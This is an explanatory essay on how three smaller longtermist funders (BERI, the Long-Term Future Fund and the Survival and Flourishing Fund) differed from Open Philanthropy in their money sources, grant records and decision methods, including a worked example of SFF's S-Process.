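# How the grants of BERI, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund differed from Open Philanthropy's before 2022

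## Who were these funders, and whose money did they give away?

Existential risks are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Between 2017 and 2021, most of the philanthropic money for reducing these risks came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three smaller grantmakers also funded this work: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). All three were longtermist, meaning that they prioritized effects on the long-run future, which in practice mostly meant reducing existential risk.

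The four funders drew on about three separate pools of money, because Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, provided most of the money for both BERI's grants programme and SFF.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz set up. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, became a separate organisation in 2017, and is now called Coefficient Giving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has received Open Philanthropy grants, describes Open Philanthropy on its *Transparency and Financials* page as "a joint initiative" with Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy for most of the period.

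Good Ventures includes the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in its own database, so anyone adding the two lists together would count that money twice. Existential risk was one of several causes that Moskovitz and Tuna funded. In December 2018, Good Ventures gave $10.4 million to a single deworming programme, about twice the largest donation that BERI's grants programme is known to have received.

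A comparison with the smaller funders has to include two of Open Philanthropy's programmes, since an AI research institute and a group that runs training workshops could apply to different ones. The first programme funded technical research and policy work on the risks of advanced AI. The second aimed to enlarge the community of people concerned with catastrophic risks by supporting groups that recruit, train and connect them. By 2025 Open Philanthropy called the two "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

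Open Philanthropy's grants in these areas went largely to charities and universities, sometimes through an intermediary. For instance, it recommended $30,000 over three years to BERI to support a university research group that Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads. BERI was created to provide this kind of support.

### BERI before it was a grantmaker

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, founded BERI in February 2017. He set it up mainly to give researchers administrative, logistical and technical help, with "occasionally financial support", according to a funding proposal BERI sent to Open Philanthropy that year (BERI 2017). Universities hire slowly and their staff keep office hours, but a small charity could find an event coordinator or a web developer within days. Most of the early help went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI),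 a Berkeley research centre. BERI had about $50,000, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a volunteer director who wanted to spend at most one day a week on it.

BERI's early money came from LTFF and Open Philanthropy. Critch asked LTFF for $50,000, and in March 2017 BERI received $14,838, all the money LTFF then had. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 that July. Good Ventures lists that grant under AI risk and says it was for hiring contractors and part-time employees to assist CHAI.

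BERI announced a grants programme in September 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled largely from BERI's own updates. The first two grants were $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another existential-risk organisation. BERI could hardly have paid them from the $50,000 it had reported a few months earlier, and Open Philanthropy's grant was for staff and contractors, so BERI must already have received other money.

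MIRI was the main organization researching agent foundations. This field uses mathematical and conceptual research to study what a rational agent is and how one could be aligned, or made to pursue what its designers intend. A typical question is how an agent should reason about a mathematical fact it has not had time to compute. Much of this work does not involve training any AI system.

### The line from Tallinn to BERI to SFF

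In December 2017 Tallinn gave BERI's grants programme about $5 million, about twelve times what Open Philanthropy had provided that summer. Tallinn was known as a developer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, and had co-founded two existential-risk institutes, one of them the Future of Life Institute. BERI also received two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 each that December, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation.

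The donation turned BERI from a support service into a sizeable grantmaker. In January 2018 it gave $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, towards buying a permanent venue. That was nearly double what BERI had asked Open Philanthropy for to cover its own running costs. Within weeks it gave another $100,000 for LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt version of an online forum about reasoning and AI. CFAR, LessWrong and a set of related groups around Berkeley make up what people in the field call the rationality community, whose members are interested in improving human judgement and very often worry about AI.

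Timelines Wiki lists the CFAR grant as general support, even though everyone involved knew about the building. A recipient may spend general support on anything it does, whereas a project grant must go towards an agreed piece of work. General support therefore makes it harder for outsiders to work out afterwards what the funder meant to pay for.

The arrangement lasted less than two years. In August 2019 BERI announced that one or more separate teams would take over its part in Tallinn's grants to charities. Griffes (2019) reproduced the notice in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. Critch, who had been "instrumental" in making those grants, would oversee the transfer and probably continue advising Tallinn. The notice did not cover grants to individuals. BERI had run a competition for those with Tallinn's money in the autumn of 2018, and it left open whether it would run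 another.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Critch established with Tallinn's support, took over much of BERI's grantmaking. SFF says its first funding was about $2 million that it received in 2019 from BERI's programme of grants to organisations, and that this money originally came from Tallinn's donations. The money was held in a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity (here the Silicon Valley Community Foundation) from which the account's holder recommends payments. All 20 grants that SFF lists for its two rounds in 2019 came from this account, and they total $1.8 million.

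From 2020, money went more directly from donors to grantees. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund" that collects applications and organises their evaluation, after which donors pay the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists three funders: Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb, and SFF's own account. Six "recommenders" evaluated the applications for them, and four agreed to be named, including Critch.

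SFF's rounds could have three funders, but most of the money came from Tallinn. He is the named source of about $22.0 million, or 83 per cent, of the roughly $26.6 million in grants that SFF lists from 2019 to 2021. SFF's own account supplied $2.9 million, McCaleb just under $1 million, and two other sources the remaining $0.7 million. Some of the money in SFF's account may also have been Tallinn's, but the $2.9 million is more than the $2 million from BERI, so the account must have taken in other money as well. The 83 per cent includes none of it.

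For most purposes, BERI's grants programme and SFF were one donor giving through two bodies, with the same adviser in both. Adding up their grants as though they were independent would mistake the donor's move from BERI to SFF for a second source of money. Including BERI's transfer to SFF in the total would also count about $2 million twice. The move could change how grants were chosen, though, because SFF brought in several recommenders, who did not all have to agree.

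Funders that depended on Tallinn also depended on the value of his assets. He held part of his wealth in cryptocurrency and sometimes donated it directly. Fortune (2020) reported that he gave 350 Ether and 50 Bitcoins to the London company Faculty AI. He also tied his giving to the cryptocurrency market. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, published in 2020, set out his commitment for the years to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* explains that his minimum for 2021 was 20,000 times the lowest price of Ether that year, or $14.4 million, and that he gave $22 million. According to *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, he had given $4.3 million the year before, mostly through SFF's rounds, which was about twice his minimum. A good part of SFF's growth between those years therefore reflects the price of Ether, and not necessarily a fivefold increase in the number of good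 projects found.

BERI returned to its original purpose of providing services to university groups, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020. It began applying for Tallinn's donations, which it had previously distributed. In the first half of 2021 alone, SFF recommended $478,000 of his money for BERI's collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts BERI's total receipts by July 2022 at more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from SFF.

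### Whom SFF could pay

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made grants to charities in its rounds. Its *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) directed projects that did not "yet have an institutional home" to a sister body, SFP, for smaller grants and service contracts.

A project with no charitable status of its own could still apply if it had a fiscal sponsor, a charity that legally receives a grant on the project's behalf. For example, the three funders of the first 2020 round gave LessWrong a total of $430,000, all of it through CFAR. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, received its grants through MIRI. An individual could sometimes be funded through an institution too. The round included $30,000 for Milan Griffes, who had posted BERI's notice the year before, to take a degree in mental health. Johns Hopkins University was the recipient of that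 grant.

The charity that received a grant is therefore a poor guide to what the grant was for. For example, money given to MIRI for AI Impacts did not fund agent foundations, so counting grants by recipient would misclassify it.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

LTFF had a different kind of owner, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where it began in 2017 as one of the EA Funds. These funds served ordinary donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Someone with a few hundred dollars to give could add it to the pool and leave the choice of recipients to the managers, who might know of opportunities the donor would never hear about.

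At first, a single manager chose the Long-Term Future Fund's grants and had little money to give. The fund's *March 2017* (2017), written in the first person, describes one grant, $14,838 to BERI. The manager knew Critch, believed he could make the project work, and thought the idea reasonable enough to try. Other donors, including the EA Giving Group, supplied the rest of the $50,000 Critch had asked for.

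A new team took over LTFF in late 2018. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), the fund was by then inviting applications from anyone for about a month at a time. That round gave $415,697 to 13 grantees, and in most cases the manager who was keenest on a grant wrote the explanation for it. Several grantees were individuals with no organisation behind them. LTFF could pay them directly, whereas SFF needed a charity to receive the money. LTFF paid Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to study self-reference, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg to write fiction with effective altruist themes, and Stag Lynn to improve his skills in AI safety. It also supported Roam Research, which makes note-taking software.

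The people running the Long-Term Future Fund kept changing. Its managers wrote in *September 2020* (2020) that Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal had joined them after a trial period and that Jonas Vollmer had joined CEA to head the EA Funds. Bergal was chairing the Long-Term Future Fund by the following spring.

The Long-Term Future Fund started out pooling gifts from individuals, but by the end of the period a large part of its income came from Tallinn, the donor behind BERI's grants and SFF. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) put spending at $1.4 million for 2020 and forecast $3–8 million for 2021. To help fund the increase, the managers applied to SFF for $1–1.5 million. SFF recommended $675,000 for LTFF in its first round of 2021 and $1,417,000 in its second, both from Tallinn.

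### Three meanings of funding diversity

Whether these arrangements made the field's funding more diverse depends on what "diverse" means. It can mean that the money went to different recipients, and the smaller funders did pay for people and projects that Open Philanthropy did not. A single donor with unusual tastes could achieve this alone, however many organisations he worked through.

It can also mean separate money and judgement, so that an applicant whom one funder turns down can go to another. Funders can be separate in this way even when they support the same recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains a $50,000 grant to Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment, partly by a wish to help it "diversify its funding base", because nearly all of its income came from two other funders. LTFF had also funded Ought in the previous round.

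The most demanding meaning is counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. A new funder may back a new project with its own money and still change little, if someone else would have paid for it. Its grant may also lead another funder to give less to the same recipient, which grantmakers call funging. The new funder's money then in effect goes to whatever the other funder does with the savings.

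LTFF's first manager, by their own account, "did not check much whether someone else could have or would have funded" BERI. Four months after LTFF's grant, Open Philanthropy gave BERI 27 times as much. The sizes and dates of the two grants don't show whether the early money helped the new organisation survive long enough to attract a large funder, or whether Open Philanthropy would have funded it anyway.

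## What do the grant records contain, and how far can they be compared?

All four funders published their grants, but in different forms and for different readers. Open Philanthropy kept a searchable table, LTFF wrote reports for its donors, SFF listed the grants recommended in each round, and BERI mentioned grants in updates on its work. To find out whether a smaller funder funded something that Open Philanthropy did not, a researcher has to match entries across all four sets of records. The same project may appear under its own name in one set and under its fiscal sponsor's name in another.

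### Open Philanthropy's database

Each row of the database has five fields: title, organisation name, focus area, amount and date. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a downloadable copy of the table, has the same five columns. Neither has a column for the number of years a grant covers or for a fiscal sponsor, but a reader can often work out the sponsor from the title. For example, the title "Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — InterACT Lab" indicates that BERI received the money on behalf of a university laboratory.

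The focus area is harder to rely on. Open Philanthropy files most of its AI safety grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but it put $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Labels also change over time. Open Philanthropy lists $2.32 million for the video producer Should We Studio under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", but an older copy of the database listed it under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Some amounts are also missing. Another grant to the University of Texas at Austin, for work on AI safety and computational complexity, has no amount, so a sum over the table treats it as zero. These grants date from 2022 or later, but the older ones are in the same table with the same columns. Anyone adding up longtermist grants from before 2022 has to search under both the old and the new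 focus area names.

A grant in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* can have more than one topic, so adding up the totals for different topics can count the same money twice. For example, the foundation files $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, under both AI and biosecurity.

Individuals are the hardest recipients to trace. LTFF usually names each person, but Open Philanthropy sometimes puts many people in one row, as with its 2022 biosecurity scholarships, which are listed under the organisation name "Scholarship (Various)". *July 2021*, the LTFF managers' report for that summer (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), mentions that Andrei Alexandru had an Open Philanthropy grant to study AI on his own before LTFF paid the fees for his master's degree. The absence of a person's name from Open Philanthropy's table is therefore only weak evidence that it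 never supported them.

### LTFF's payout reports

LTFF's reports contain much more detail about each grant. They usually list the recipient, amount and purpose, followed by a manager's explanation that may run to several paragraphs and include doubts. Most of what they omit is the work of people who wanted privacy.

In its May 2021 report, the Long-Term Future Fund said it had referred two grants, totaling $120,000, to private funders. Those funders did not have to report anything publicly, and the fund's total excludes the money. Two other recipients are listed as "Anonymous". One received $33,000 for research on how AI systems learn from human preferences, and the other received $41,869 for the third and fourth years of a doctorate. The managers also showed each report to the grantees before publishing it, which may have softened some of the criticism.

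By its July 2021 report, LTFF had made public write-ups optional for grantees. This made its record less complete when the fund was growing fastest, as its spending more than tripled that year.

Some grants changed after the managers approved them. They first recorded $572,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risk run by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, then cut this to $200,000 because another donor had paid the remaining $372,000. The report's total of $982,469 must use the lower figure, since the grants would add up to more with the higher one. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, never took up a $10,000 grant for a competition to build better measures of happiness, though it is still listed.

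Bergal and colleagues did not name the donor who paid for most of the tournament, or the funder that covered $80,000 of the $257,000 requested to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as an independent nonprofit. LTFF's reports are therefore good evidence that someone else was willing to pay for a project, but they often don't show whether it was Open Philanthropy.

Dates also need care. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out its "April 2019" round on 21 March. The July 2021 report has a payout date of 2 October at the top but July in the text. A discrepancy of a few months hardly affects an annual total, but it could reverse the order in which two funders appear to have backed the same grantee.

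### SFF's lists and the recommenders' veto

SFF keeps a running list of grants on its homepage and has published an announcement for each round since late 2019. Both list the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the charity receiving it and the purpose, which is nearly always "general support".

The homepage list is also incomplete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) includes 15 grants from Tallinn, worth $1.09 million, that are missing from the homepage. These grants make up more than half of that round. They include $150,000 for the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, and $50,000 for the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub. But the homepage lists an earlier 2019 round, worth $880,000, so a full count has to combine the homepage and the announcement.

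SFF's listed amounts are recommendations, and SFF warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons and that it might add others later. SFF also let some grants go unlisted. In the last round of 2019, any one recommender could keep an organisation out of the publicly endorsed grants, but a funder who had learned about the organisation during the round could still support it.

SFF promised that its homepage would show every grant from its own account, endorsed or not. The veto could therefore hide only grants from the other funders, mainly Tallinn and McCaleb.

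The veto rule changed from round to round. In the first half of 2020, the recommenders voted unanimously to abolish the veto, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement. It was back by the end of that year. It appears in the fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), but not in its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

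Because of this gap, SFF's lists probably understate how many odd or contentious projects its funders supported. SFF designed its process to favour grants that at least one recommender was excited about, even if others were not. A vetoed grant would be one that a funder wanted to make but some recommender disliked enough to keep off the list, and these grants seem more likely than most to have gone to such projects.

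Tallinn's own accounts of his giving limit how much money could be missing from SFF's lists. The lists name him as the source of $3.6 million of the $4.3 million he reported giving in 2020, and $18.4 million of the $22 million he reported for 2021. If his totals are complete and cover the same dates as the lists, vetoed grants from him came to no more than $0.7 million in 2020 and $3.6 million in 2021. The true amounts are probably a good deal smaller, because the difference also includes anything he gave outside SFF.

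The records for the last round can also be checked against SFF's forecast. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a notice inviting applications, SFF expected to distribute $8–12 million. The grants it later listed total $9.6 million, within that range.

### BERI's updates

BERI has the patchiest record of the four. Its grants to MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, CFAR and LessWrong in 2017 and early 2018 total $1.1 million. The transfer to SFF left roughly $3 million of Tallinn's donation for BERI's own grantees, or more if he had made further gifts beforehand. The four grants therefore account for about a third of the money. Much of the rest presumably went to other organisations and to the winners of the 2018 competition for individuals.

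With a record like this, a grant that does appear is good evidence that BERI supported a project. A project's absence shows very little.

### Totals by year

The table shows grants in millions of dollars, by the year the funder announced or paid them. The last column leaves out SFF's grants to LTFF, because LTFF regranted that money.

| Year | SFF | LTFF | BERI (the four grants above) | All three, without SFF's grants to LTFF |
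|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2018 | – | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2019 | 2.9 | 1.8 | – | 4.7 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 1.4 | – | 6.9 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 4.7 | – | 22.0 |
| Total | 27.7 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 35.6 |

Some rows and columns are off by 0.1 because of rounding. SFF granted $2.0 million, $1.8 million, $3.6 million, $9.8 million and $9.6 million in its five rounds from late 2019 to the end of 2021, or $26.8 million in all. The earlier round in 2019 brings this to $27.7 million. LTFF's figure for 2021 combines three reports, of $1.65 million, $0.98 million and $2.08 million. Including BERI's undocumented grants, the three smaller funders gave roughly $37 million or $38 million over the five years.

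The yearly totals depended heavily on a few donors. In early 2019, for instance, LTFF unexpectedly received about $715,000 from one donation after it had closed a round to applications. The managers reopened applications for two weeks and then granted $875,150, about half of what the fund gave that year.

Open Philanthropy gave far more money. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. That grant was larger than the total of all the grants SFF listed up to the end of 2021, and about four-fifths of what the three smaller funders together gave in the whole period.

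The ratio for any one year depends heavily on how one counts multi-year awards. Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants in 2019 came to roughly $90 million, about 20 times the smaller funders' total. But $55 million of this was a five-year award to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The ratio falls to about ten to one if only one year's share of that award is counted, or about 12 to one if a year's share of the OpenAI grant is also added. These ratios are rough, since the $90 million is an estimate and other grants also ran for several years.

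The gap had narrowed by 2021, because the smaller funders' total had grown nearly fivefold in two years. If Open Philanthropy had given only as much as in 2019, the ratio would have been about four to one. It gave more, so the actual ratio was higher, though still well below 20 to one. For most of the period, then, the smaller funders could not have replaced Open Philanthropy's support for a large organisation. They could easily cover a researcher's salary or a small group's budget, and differences in the funders' choices should be easiest to find among grants of that size.

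### Deciding what a grant was for

Fiscal sponsorship is the most common source of error, because a grant listed under one organization may be for a project it sponsors. All of the $303,000 that SFF listed for MIRI in the first half of 2021 was for AI Impacts, as was the $100,000 in the last round of 2019. CFAR likewise received $1,055,000 for LessWrong in early 2021, on top of its own grant.

Open Philanthropy's entries can mislead in the same way. In January 2018 it gave CFAR $560,000 for SPARC, a summer programme for secondary-school students, separately from its general support for CFAR. The sensible rule is to count a grant towards the project that spent the money, whichever charity received it. General support counts towards the organisation's main activity at the time, unless the funder specified a narrower purpose.

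Even the name of the project may differ between lists. SFF's announcement for early 2021 describes a grant of $253,000 to BERI as support for Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, two researchers working on AI governance. SFF's homepage describes the same grant as general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both versions count as AI governance, but someone looking for grants to individuals would find this one only in the announcement. The announcement is the better version to follow because it is more specific.

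Grants that cover several years also need consistent treatment. Good Ventures lists the three-year grant for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group as a single award in September 2024, and LTFF recorded the $250,000 for Amon Elders's doctorate the same way. Spreading each award over its term would be better in principle, but the lists rarely include a grant's intended length. It is more practical to count the full amount in the year of the award and mention the term wherever it would change a comparison.

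Money that passed from one funder to another should count only once. Adding SFF's total to LTFF's would double-count some of the $2.1 million that Tallinn gave LTFF through SFF in two grants in 2021. It would also count some of that money before any project had received it, because SFF planned to distribute the larger grant only at the end of November, and LTFF probably spent most of that grant in 2022. A comparison of which projects received support should count LTFF's own grants.

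The grants to David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety group at Cambridge, involved a smaller transfer. LTFF gave him $200,000 in early 2021. It explained that it had expected SFF to want to support him too, and had agreed that the first $120,000 of any SFF money for him would come back to LTFF. SFF then recommended $1 million. The two lists add up to $1.2 million, but if the funders kept to the agreement, he received $1.08 million. The table above does not correct for this, or for another $100,000 that LTFF hoped to recover from a different grant.

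Deciding whether a project was "unusual" takes more judgement. A project counts as unusual here if it fell outside AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and effective altruism community building, or if the group behind it had little standing among mainstream funders. The first test is fairly easy to apply. For example, the Longevity Research Institute, which received $300,000 in SFF's last round of 2019, more than any other organisation, worked outside all four fields. Standing is harder to judge from a list of grants, because other funders may have doubted a group with no earlier funding, or the group may just have been new.

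A researcher should say that Open Philanthropy did not fund a project before 2022 only after finding no grant to it under its own name, an earlier name or a fiscal sponsor's name. The absence of a grant is reasonably good evidence for an established organisation but much weaker evidence for an individual, because Open Philanthropy's records include pooled entries and LTFF did not name some donors.

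## How did each funder choose, and what did its method favour?

The four funders handled disagreement between evaluators differently. Open Philanthropy usually relied on one or two investigators and the approval of senior staff. LTFF's managers voted and then looked for consensus, while Critch guided BERI's grants to organisations. SFF divided its money among several recommenders, each of whom could direct a share to a project the others disliked. Contentious projects therefore had the best chance under SFF's method, but its grants also depended heavily on who applied, who judged the applications and what Tallinn wanted.

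### Open Philanthropy's investigators and committee

An Open Philanthropy grant normally began with a grant investigator, a staff member who looked into the organisation and made the case for funding it. The investigator could consult technical advisers about specialised research, and Open Philanthropy's leadership had to approve the grant before Good Ventures paid it.

For example, Nick Beckstead and Claire Zabel investigated a $1 million, two-year grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation. According to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* (2019), someone else wrote the published explanation of their reasons, and both the investigators and the grantee's staff reviewed it.

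Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based", meaning it accepted that most projects may fail if a few succeed well enough to make up for the rest. For instance, a one-in-ten chance of doing $100 million worth of good would be a better use of $1 million than a certainty of doing $2 million worth. Relying on one investigator suits this approach, because fewer people have to accept a strange idea. But the investigator still has to come across the idea, find time to study it and defend it to senior staff.

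By 2019 Open Philanthropy had become less comfortable leaving decisions on its largest effective altruism grants to one person. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that these grantees had grown, and that staff struggled to decide how much each should get. Staff also felt they didn't understand the organisations well enough, given how much of their funding Open Philanthropy provided.

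The new committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read material from the organisations and met to discuss them. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these proposals to set the grants.

It hoped that involving more people would make its decisions "less idiosyncratic", but it avoided majority votes and consensus to leave room for individual judgement. Averaging the members' preferred amounts could reduce a grant that only one member liked without eliminating it. If one of five members wanted to give a group $1 million and the other four wanted to give it nothing, the group would get $200,000 under averaging but nothing under a majority vote.

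The committee set the amount of the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and of two grants to CEA that Open Philanthropy said totalled $7.5 million. In both cases, Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. The committee therefore mainly affected how much existing grantees received. It was not designed to find new projects, and named investigators continued to handle other grants, including the one to the Effective Altruism Foundation.

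Open Philanthropy also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations, so a large grant was weaker evidence of careful vetting than some donors assumed. The committee ended in February 2022, and two of Open Philanthropy's programme teams took over its work.

### LTFF's votes and written reasons

Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). For its April 2019 round, the fund used "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". Managers could form a view before hearing their colleagues and still change each other's minds in discussion. A project with one enthusiastic supporter could win a grant, but that supporter had to persuade colleagues and could not spend a personal share of the money.

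The managers' written reasons show how much they relied on personal judgement. Alex Zhu recommended three grants of $30,000 each for independent research on basic concepts in AI safety. He justified all three by saying that the research was promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the researcher. One recipient, Anand Srinivasan, had co-founded a software company with Zhu. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of the work.

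Oliver Habryka, another manager, recommended $30,000 for the doctoral student Alex Turner even though he doubted that Turner's line of research would solve the central problems of AI alignment. He admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and sought criticism early. But he wrote that he probably would not have recommended the grant without the support of other researchers he trusted. Habryka felt least confident about a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety. He accepted less vetting because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

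Because the grants were small, a mistake would cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a manager could afford to support someone on the strength of a few conversations and some references. But this approach gave people who already knew the managers, or knew their friends, an advantage over equally able strangers.

By September 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund was planning stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances. Managers had also begun to step aside from some decisions. Adam Gleave took no part in the decision to fund CHAI, where he was a graduate student, and Asya Bergal took no part in the decision on AI Impacts, where she worked as a contractor.

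The Long-Term Future Fund's managers planned to keep focusing on individuals and small projects. They argued that ordinary donors could not easily make such grants and that Open Philanthropy was less active there. The 12 grants in their September 2020 report averaged about $33,000. The fund then made 27 grants worth $1,650,795, or about $61,000 each, between November and its next report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). When it supported established organisations, it often tried to pay only a "fair share" of the budget. Its $75,000 grant to AI Impacts covered about a fifth of that group's costs.

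CEA had to approve the LTFF managers' recommendations, and it turned down a $20,000 grant for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout among people in effective altruism and existential-risk work. The first version of the grant did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. CEA then declined a revised version because it fell outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor funded it instead.

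In a 2020 survey, donors rated their likelihood of recommending LTFF to others at 6.5 out of 10 on average, and some asked for more grants to established institutions. EA Funds considered offering those donors a separate fund that would mainly support organisations Open Philanthropy already backed, which would have let LTFF keep making less conventional grants.

### BERI's adviser and its competition

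BERI left much less evidence about how it chose organisations. Critch guided those grants, and BERI seems to have had no formal scoring system for them. A funder that relies on one trusted adviser can move quickly, as BERI did when it gave CFAR $800,000 the month after Tallinn's donation. But projects the adviser does not know or understand have little chance of funding, and outsiders cannot tell which alternatives he considered.

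The 2018 competition for individuals was more formal. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative invited applications until 30 June and set a budget of $750,000. A full-time project could receive up to $300,000 a year, including at most $150,000 in salary. At that maximum, the budget would have paid for two and a half full-time projects for a year. Someone working on a project one day a week could receive up to $60,000.

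BERI planned to have an anonymous committee of at least three people rank the projects, and then to fund them from the top until the money ran out. Each member needed at least a year's experience of leadership, management or research at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival. At least 21 per cent of the committee had to come from outside BERI, so one outsider was enough for a committee of three or four.

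BERI did not explain how the committee would combine its members' rankings. But in a single ranked list, a divisive project has to outrank projects that everyone quite likes. The experience requirement also meant that people already working in the field would judge the projects.

BERI expected some of the projects to fail. It would ask for the money back only if a grantee had not tried hard and BERI had learned little from the failure. When a reader worried that this threat would make grantees feel insecure, BERI replied that repayment was unlikely and offered nervous grantees regular check-ins.

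### How the S-Process worked

SFF replaced the shared ranking with the S-Process (the "S" stands for simulation), which Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed. According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on six recommenders for each round, who read the applications and meet several times to discuss them.

Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, which describes how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. This value normally falls as the project receives more. The first $50,000 might pay for a group's only researcher, and a later $50,000 for a more comfortable office.

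To set the function, a recommender chooses the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. If the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar is

v(x) = v₀(1 − x/m),

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar, x is the money the project has already received and m is the most it could use. A project with a first-dollar value of 10 that could use $100,000 would have a value of 5 after receiving $50,000.

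Funders complete similar functions for the recommenders. A funder might strongly prefer one recommender's advice on the first $200,000 and then want a second opinion. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late 2020 round, recommenders adjusted their functions as they talked to each other, and funders could adjust theirs too.

The software then simulates spending the money in steps of $1,000. At each step, it assigns the $1,000 to the recommender the funder currently values most, and then to the project that recommender currently values most. It updates the values and repeats until the money runs out. The software never compares one recommender's scores with another's, so a recommender cannot gain a larger share of the budget by doubling every score.

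Funders and recommenders can change their inputs and see how the grants would change before anyone spends money. In early 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund said it might have used some randomness to choose between borderline grants that did not all fit the budget. The software recommended exact amounts, but the funders could then adjust them and make other grants based on what they had learned.

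### An invented example

Suppose a funder has $100,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. A theory lab and a training course have applied, and each could use up to $100,000. On a scale from −10 to 10, Ana gives the lab 10 and Ben gives it −6. Both give the course 4. The lab's average is 2 and the course's is 4, so if the funder ranks projects by average score, the course gets all $100,000.

Suppose the funder uses the S-Process and trusts Ana and Ben equally, so each allocates $50,000. Each score becomes the value of the first dollar a grantee receives, and the value of further dollars falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. Ben doesn't want to fund the lab, so he enters zero for it and puts his $50,000 into the course. Ana gives the lab her $50,000, which is half the total budget, because even her last dollar is worth about 5 there and only about 2 at the course.

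A method like the Open Philanthropy committee's produces a result in between. If Ana divided the full $100,000 alone, she would give the lab about $71,000 and the course about $29,000, because she would then value the next dollar equally at either project. Ben would give the full amount to the course. Averaging their proposals gives the lab about $36,000.

| Method | Theory lab | Training course |
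|---|---|---|
| Fund the highest average score | $0 | $100,000 |
| Average two separate proposals | $36,000 | $64,000 |
| Delegate half to each recommender | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Delegate everything to Ana | $71,000 | $29,000 |

The lab gets more money under equal delegation than under averaged proposals because Ana can see that Ben is paying for the course, so she moves her share to the lab. Seeing each other's choices also gives recommenders a reason to be strategic. Ana could leave a popular project for someone else to fund and save her money for her own favourite.

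The example also shows a weakness of delegation. Ben's low score would reduce an average, but under delegation it has the same effect as indifference. This is an advantage if Ben merely fails to see the lab's promise, but it also lets Ana fund the lab when he knows it would do serious harm. With six recommenders, any of them could make the mistake of funding a harmful lab.

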